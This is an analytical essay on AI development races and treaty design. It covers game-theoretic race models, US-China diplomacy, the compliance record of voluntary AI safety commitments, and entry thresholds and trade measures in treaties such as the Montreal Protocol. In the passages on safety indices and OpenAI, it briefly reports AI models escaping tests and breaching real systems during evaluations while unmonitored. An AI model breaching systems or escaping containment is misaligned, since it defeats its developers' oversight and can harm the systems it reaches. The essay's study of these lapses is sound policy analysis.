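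If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, which makes dropping every precaution worth two-thirds of the full range of capability, the probability of disaster is 25 percent. It rises to 70 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. In this model, the fear of losing can make disaster much more likely, even though no team wants one.

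Information can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from 25 to 50 percent if each team learns its own capability, and to 52 percent if each also learns the other's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. But when enmity is 0.5, learning the other team's capability as well lowers the risk from about 33 to 30 percent.

More competitors usually raise the risk too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

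The finding about information would be a problem for any treaty that relies on inspection, but it depends on how decisive a small lead is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they discover they are close. In the model, public information was less risky than private information unless a small lead made victory much more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors had assumed the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins. Nobody knows which assumption fits AI better, and a government's view on this question ought to affect how much it is willing to disclose.

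Leaders also worry that a safety rule will let a rival catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that improve their knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing. In the model, a closer race can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, that state waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a decent chance of winning, it deploys technology it barely understands, and the risk falls if it catches up.

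In the same model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one low-enmity calculation, both states always deployed the most powerful version they could when each attempt carried a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they could hold back as long as one was ahead, and use a weaker version if they drew level. Safety research that cut the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent would therefore give both states a reason to deploy a technology they had been holding back. Further improvements would then reduce the danger. Lower enmity, however, never made the race riskier.

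Stafford and colleagues mostly report the safest outcome that the incentives allow, which is optimistic. They note that in a middle range, each state holds back only if it expects the other to do so, as in the assurance game. The two could easily end up in the worse outcome.

Most of these models involve a single choice or a race with a finish line, but real rivals watch each other for years. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. At low risk, a company continues whatever its rival does, and at high risk, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. These cases match the two zones of the worked example. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. A company is willing to stop first because its rival will see this and then prefer to stop as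 well.

That result fails when companies are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, or when trust is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With a middling amount, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm in the middle range, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news instead of stopping first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

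*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches a more hopeful result by letting companies pause and resume. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of that research. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern neither company would want to depart from). In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when risk is high, only pacing is. A company can pause at high risk without a promise from its rival, because the rival, once in front, has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. In the worked example, racing is always the best reply to a racer, but there the rivals choose only once and cannot respond to each other.

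Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can keep a new system in-house for some months, it can build a larger lead before anyone responds, so cheating is more profitable. Both models assume that companies care only about their own profits, which end if a disaster occurs. Executives who also care about harm to other people would be easier to restrain.

Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers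 had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held.

In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less robust. It was statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a disaster they would share. At most, it suggests that one player's unsafe choice makes the other's more likely, and that a larger penalty may not stop people who are watching their opponent.

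### Leaders fear losing a lead, followers fear staying behind

Two states with equal prospects might settle an assurance game by exchanging promises, but the United States and China do not see themselves as equals in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The following month the administration restricted sales of such chips to China.

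American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on the risks of AI. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they would not negotiate over their policies for protecting technology. At the talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. The governments did not announce a new AI dialogue until September 2026.

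The Geneva talks show how difficult it is to separate safety from competition. American officials would see a limit on the size of training runs as a precaution, but Chinese officials could see it as another form of chip control. American officials also had to consider whether China would use any slowdown to catch up. Vice-President JD Vance was blunter at the Paris summit in February 2025, where he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

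Many developing countries are not about to overtake anyone, but they fear that the countries already ahead will write rules that keep others out. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were parties to none. That July the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China did not create these countries' concern, but it gains from speaking for them, since opposing rules that lock in the current order also protects its own efforts to catch up.

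The United States gave other countries some grounds to distrust AI safety rules in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. About 120 countries fell into a middle group, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, while 18 close partners faced few restrictions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The rule was partly meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries, but a minister in Delhi could reasonably conclude that a safety rule might one day be used to limit India's computing power. India had long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

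A treaty can ease this fear by giving the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses its benefit if it cheats. But when being ahead brings large rewards, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. This condition is discouraging for AI because governments disagree about how large the gap is.

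Both kinds of fear were visible at the third summit on the military use of AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The final text contained 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Although it was not legally binding, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

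By 26 February, the number of countries endorsing the 2026 text had risen to 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's RSIS. More than 50 countries had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, and more than 60 the second in 2024. The United States endorsed both earlier texts, and China endorsed the first. (Dawn reports that China endorsed neither, but the RSIS account is more detailed.) The 2026 text was the first that neither country endorsed.

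Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. In his view, the United States feared that rules would erode its first-mover advantage, while China objected that the principles were vague and did nothing to balance the advantages of countries that had started early. China also wanted room to develop its own systems while catching up. He added that neither country could check whether the other complied. This is one journalist's interpretation, and it is predictably harder on Washington than on Beijing. Officially, China said only that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage, and that it would modernise its forces with AI without entering an arms race.

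Fear of a rival cannot be the whole explanation, because the two countries were already rivals in 2023, when both endorsed a text. Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The 2026 text contained greater demands than its predecessors, so governments had more to lose by signing it, even though no court could enforce it.

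The result was similar for nuclear weapons. An expert commission had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, but the A Coruña text left this out. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state had either voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risks. Biden and Xi had accepted much the same principle in a political statement a year earlier, so the nuclear powers were probably more reluctant to be bound by others than to accept the principle itself.

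### Going first on foreign bribery

The United States once adopted a costly rule two decades before its competitors did. In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, that they had made over $300 million in questionable or illegal payments. Lockheed, an aircraft manufacturer, had bribed the prime minister of Japan. In December 1977, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other large exporting country had a comparable law, and Germany and France still let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits.

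Bribery threatens no shared disaster, so L in the worked example would be close to zero and no country would have reason to go first. Congress acted anyway because it cared about more than lost contracts, including the embarrassment of allied governments and voters' anger after Watergate. A domestic scandal can therefore push a country to go first when trust in its rivals would not be enough.

In a 1981 survey by Congress's auditors, more than 30 percent of the responding firms that did business abroad said they had lost sales because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. When President Clinton signed amendments to the act in 1998, he said companies were losing an estimated $30 billion a year in contracts to foreign bribery. Such figures are hard to trust, because a company that loses a contract to a briber might have lost it anyway and has every reason to blame the law.

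Independent studies disagreed about how much the law hurt American companies. In 1984 the business scholar John Graham compared American exports to corrupt countries with exports elsewhere and found no sign that the law had reduced them. The economist James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity in bribery-prone countries had fallen sharply after 1977. Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra, who studies international business, reported in 2008 that American investors became more wary of corrupt countries only after other exporting countries had passed similar laws. Together, these studies suggest that the first mover lost some business, but probably less than its companies claimed. The loss may also have been modest because American prosecutors brought only a handful of cases a year before the 2000s, so it is weak evidence of what a strictly enforced law would cost.

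In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement with other members of the OECD. OECD members adopted a convention against foreign bribery in November 1997, and it took effect in February 1999. Germany and France then had to criminalise the bribes they had been subsidising. American prosecutors could also pursue foreign companies that sold shares in New York, which made American law useful against foreign competitors. In 2008 the German engineering firm Siemens paid $800 million to settle American bribery charges, and foreign firms have paid most of the largest penalties since then. Moving first had put the United States at some disadvantage, but it ended up with considerable power over how others did business.

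The fear of losing to rivals nevertheless returned on 10 February 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery cases for 180 days, on the ground that excessive enforcement made American companies less competitive. Prosecutors resumed that June under narrower guidelines and had to consider whether a bribe had deprived specific American companies of fair competition. America's main competitors had by then been parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention for over two decades, but many of them hardly enforced it. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International had rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Despite the American pause, Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption taskforce within six weeks of Trump's order.

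## Do signatories keep AI safety promises that nobody enforces?

Unlike the commitments of parties to the OECD's bribery convention, AI companies' promises are mostly not legally binding. Researchers who have checked these promises report that the leading companies have done much of what they promised, but several have weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

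### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They then searched for evidence that each company had met each indicator by the end of 2024, using only material the companies had published themselves.

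The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, because Palantir, a data company, gets no points in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

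A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although only eight of the 16 made models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were vague.

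The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including ten of the 16 original signatories. The six missing signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, though METR may not count every document they have issued. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). At least two signatories were therefore more than a year late in publishing a framework, which was one of the easiest promises to keep.

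The published frameworks are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, weighted by how important the researchers judged each one to be. Frameworks lost points for wording such as "we may consider" instead of "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries and go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so the low scores are stronger evidence that the policies are thin than that the companies broke their promises.

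The *AI Safety Index* covers conduct as well as policies. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. In the report's table, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+. The experts applied their own standards of good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for stricter rules. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute had organised.

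The index gave OpenAI its best score for risk assessment in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The two companies with the highest grades had both let models escape from tests, so a high grade for testing evidently did not mean that the tests were safe. The grades may still be right about who is more careful, since both companies disclosed what had happened and a less open company might not have.

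### Publishing a policy and following it

Google published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, four days before companies signed the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, without a model card, which is a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such information for significant new releases. It published the card on 16 April, and critics said it lacked detail.

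Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. Whether Google broke a promise depends on whether a model that the public can use counts as released when the company calls it experimental. The three-week delay did no known harm, but nobody had the authority to settle the question, so Google and its critics could both keep claiming to be right.

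Outsiders may not know whether the team that carries out a policy still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither account proves that OpenAI broke a safety promise.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about the Hugging Face attack. It admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company has since required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 percent more computing power. The extra computing may help explain why a company with an elaborate safety policy can still leave a gap in its daily practice.

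One remedy is to let outsiders check compliance. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that a third party will review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic commissions the review, and the reviewer does not judge whether the procedures made the models safe. The review would still give the public better evidence than the company's own account.

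### Promises that depend on rivals

Keeping the Seoul promise to stop at a risk threshold puts a company at a particular disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. By mid-2026, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* had concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

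Some of these changes are competitor clauses, which let a company relax its own safety rule if rivals do not follow a similar one. Under Anthropic's version, some duties instead begin only when its rivals behave well or fall behind.

| Company | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, subject to four conditions |
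| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | It may decide not to adopt all of its own |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model | It must delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk | It must match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
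| Anthropic (July 2026) | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI introduced its clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before lowering a requirement, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the clause as a response to a changing field. This is understandable, since a company removes little danger by withholding something the public can already get elsewhere. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes several critics, including Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, who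 saw a race to the bottom. The four conditions limit the clause considerably on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI was stricter in 2026 than its clause required. It paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The post also describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to advance to the next stage. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complained that the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

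In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below the threshold. In the second version, from February 2025, it turned many of the precautions into recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer took them. It added that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* judged that this and later revisions had effectively voided the earlier pledge. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, from April 2026.

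Anthropic gave the fullest explanation for dropping a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's original policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

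Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. For example, it could no longer easily show that its models posed little biological risk, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

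Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It credited the earlier versions with pushing its staff to build better filters against biological weapons and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

Under the new policy, neither of Anthropic's duties to delay applies in a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That argument is convincing if rivals would ignore a pause, but less so if they would slow down in response, as they sometimes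 do in the models of Fudenberg and Koh.

Critics disagreed over how bad the change was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently later. A reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If so,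 Anthropic had benefited from a stronger promise than the one it had written down.

The competitor clauses also differ in what happens when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is the usual situation. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's strictest duties start only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information. France's ratification of the eight-hour day depended on other countries' ratifications, which anyone could verify. No similar public act lets an AI company verify that a rival has adequate safeguards.

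### Why do states mostly keep their treaties?

Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether promises between states need enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case that they don't in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states generally keep their treaties because they negotiated terms that suited them, because their officials save effort by following an established rule, and because they feel obliged to honour an agreement. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change conduct. They therefore recommended reporting, help and discussion over sanctions, which are expensive and rarely used.

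Much of the AI record fits their account. The scorers of the White House commitments often disagreed because the text was vague, and Anthropic doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. Clearer wording and technical help would address these problems without fines. But neither problem explains why Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a document.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was high but revealed little about how treaties work. They argued that states mostly sign agreements that require little change from what they would have done anyway. They called agreements that require a large change "deep", and argued that these need strong enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

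A regulator who sees every company run a cheap safety test learns almost nothing about whether they would run an expensive one. Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a test, and inspectors catch half of those who skip it. To deter the company, the fine must be more than $20 million, so that the expected fine exceeds the saving. If the test would also delay a product and cost the company $500 million in sales, the fine must be more than $1.02 billion.

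This argument explains the pattern in the White House scores quite well. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want the information anyway. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which is what someone would need to know to measure its depth. The pledge to pause was much deeper, and four leading companies weakened it. But the argument can become circular. If a state obeys a demanding rule without the threat of punishment, a sceptic can always say that the rule must have been less demanding than it looked.

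Jana von Stein addressed the related problem of selection in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its agreement, which forbids them to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced them. Von Stein objected that countries often removed their restrictions before accepting the article. When she estimated the decisions to accept and to comply together, allowing for hidden factors that might affect both, most of the article's apparent influence disappeared.

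Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that looked similar but had not accepted it, and still found that acceptance made restrictions less likely. Their method can match countries only on characteristics that researchers can observe, while von Stein's depends on assumptions about unobserved characteristics. Treaties probably both attract states that already intend to comply and make it somewhat harder for those states to change their minds.

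The same difficulty affects the AI studies. The first companies to make commitments to the White House averaged 69 percent, while those that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. Companies that already cared about safety had more reason to sign early and join the forum, so these differences don't show that doing either made a company safer.

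The largest review of the evidence on treaties favours the sceptics. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed likely to improve results. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through long legal processes, which gives Chayes and Chayes some support.

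The review is a strong reason to doubt that an AI treaty without enforcement would change much, but an average over such different treaties cannot predict how one on AI would turn out. The result on enforcement also has a selection problem, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Statistical studies are also badly suited to preventive rules, because researchers can count tariffs and political prisoners but not the disasters that a ban prevented.

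### Leaving the landmine ban

States can also comply with a treaty for years and then leave it when circumstances change. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which Russian troops laid mines over large areas, led its neighbours to reconsider the mine ban. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it because the military threat had grown. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Finland's parliament had approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

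None of the explanations that Chayes and Chayes gave for breaches applies here. The text was clear, and the five countries had the means to comply and did so until they left. The argument about depth fits better, because the ban required a much greater sacrifice once an invasion seemed possible. But Finland had already made a real sacrifice for more than a decade without any threat of punishment. Its army had wanted mines to defend a long border with Russia, so Finland joined only in 2012, and it then destroyed about a million of them.

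Supporters of withdrawal argued that mines would help small armies slow an invader who was also using them. Opponents replied that mines mostly hurt civilians, often years after a war, and that each departure would make it easier for others to leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, as did most other parties, so the norm failed where the threat was greatest but not everywhere.

A state's withdrawal from the Ottawa landmine treaty takes effect only after six months, or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave during its war with Russia. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for that. Companies face no such delay when they revise their own safety policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, took effect on the day the company announced it.

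## Which treaty terms make it safer to go first?

A right to leave, like the one Finland used to quit the landmine ban, makes a demanding promise less risky. Treaty drafters can also protect states that join early by postponing the treaty's duties until rivals have joined or a danger has appeared, and by making it expensive for other countries to stay out.

### Binding nobody until enough rivals have joined

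An entry threshold protects a government that ratifies a costly treaty early if its rivals never do. In the example of the two rivals, where L is the damage each expects from a disaster, suppose a treaty takes effect only when both have ratified. A side that ratifies gets 3 if its rival also ratifies and obeys, and 1 − L if the rival refuses, since both then go on racing. A side that refuses gets 1 − L whatever the rival does. A side therefore risks nothing by ratifying, however little it trusts its rival to ratify too. Without a treaty, restraint made sense only if p, the chance of the rival's restraint, was greater than 1/L. Trust matters again once the treaty is in force, because a rival may ratify and then cheat.

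To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of CFCs and the other chemicals it controlled. The United States used roughly 30 percent, so the protocol could hardly take effect without it, but no country had a formal veto. American negotiators had once proposed a threshold of 90 percent, which would have let any party with more than a tenth of consumption block the treaty alone. The United States ratified in April 1988, and the European Community and most of its members followed in December. When the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, its parties accounted for about 82 percent of consumption.

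A threshold based on shares can also give a latecomer great bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join in 2001, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which accounted for about 17 percent. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

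The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only if 44 named states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and belonged to the conference that negotiated the treaty. Britain, China and Russia wanted the ban to bind India, Israel and Pakistan too. India objected that nobody could make it join by putting it on a list, and refused to sign.

The test ban treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify. More than 170 other states have ratified, but they cannot use the treaty's on-site inspections until it is in force.

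The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect without entering into force. A preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that detected North Korea's explosions, and no other country announced a nuclear test between 1998 and 2025. But the treaty cannot take full effect until 44 listed governments ratify it, so each of them, including North Korea's, has a veto. The drafters could have let the ratifying states bring it into force among themselves after some years. Instead, the text only lets those states hold conferences to encourage the others to ratify.

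The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life outside national waters, gave no single country a veto because it needed only 60 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. Governments adopted it in June 2023, according to The Star's *UN cannot allow violations of international law to become normalised* (2024). Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* reports that it passed the threshold in September 2025. Neither the United States nor China was among the first 60 to ratify.

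An AI treaty could take effect once the countries that have ratified it hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that one country has 70 percent, a second has 15 percent and all others together have 15 percent. With a threshold of two-thirds, the treaty could bind the first country while the second stayed out, which the first would probably never accept. With a threshold of 90 percent, the treaty could not take effect without both. Any threshold that reassures the two leaders will therefore give each of them a veto, but it need not give one to dozens of other countries, as the test ban treaty does by listing the states that must ratify it.

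### Closing markets to countries that stay out

Even after a treaty takes effect, its parties may lose business to countries outside it. In the ozone talks, negotiators worried that chemical firms would move production to countries without limits and export CFCs from there. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-parties too. They also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A non-party that could show it was meeting the protocol's limits was exempt.

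In the two-rival example, if L is 0.5, a side that races against a restrained rival gets 3.5, compared with 3 for restraint. If trade restrictions reduce the racer's payoff by more than 0.5, restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, so the restrictions work only when enough countries are already in the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol's success similarly. The entry threshold ensured that the group was large from the first day, and the trade measures made each remaining country want to join. These measures probably influenced South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, which joined in 1992.

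The threat of trade restrictions did not bring in China and India, which had large home markets and expected to use far more CFCs as they grew richer. In London in 1990, the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They agreed to give it $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

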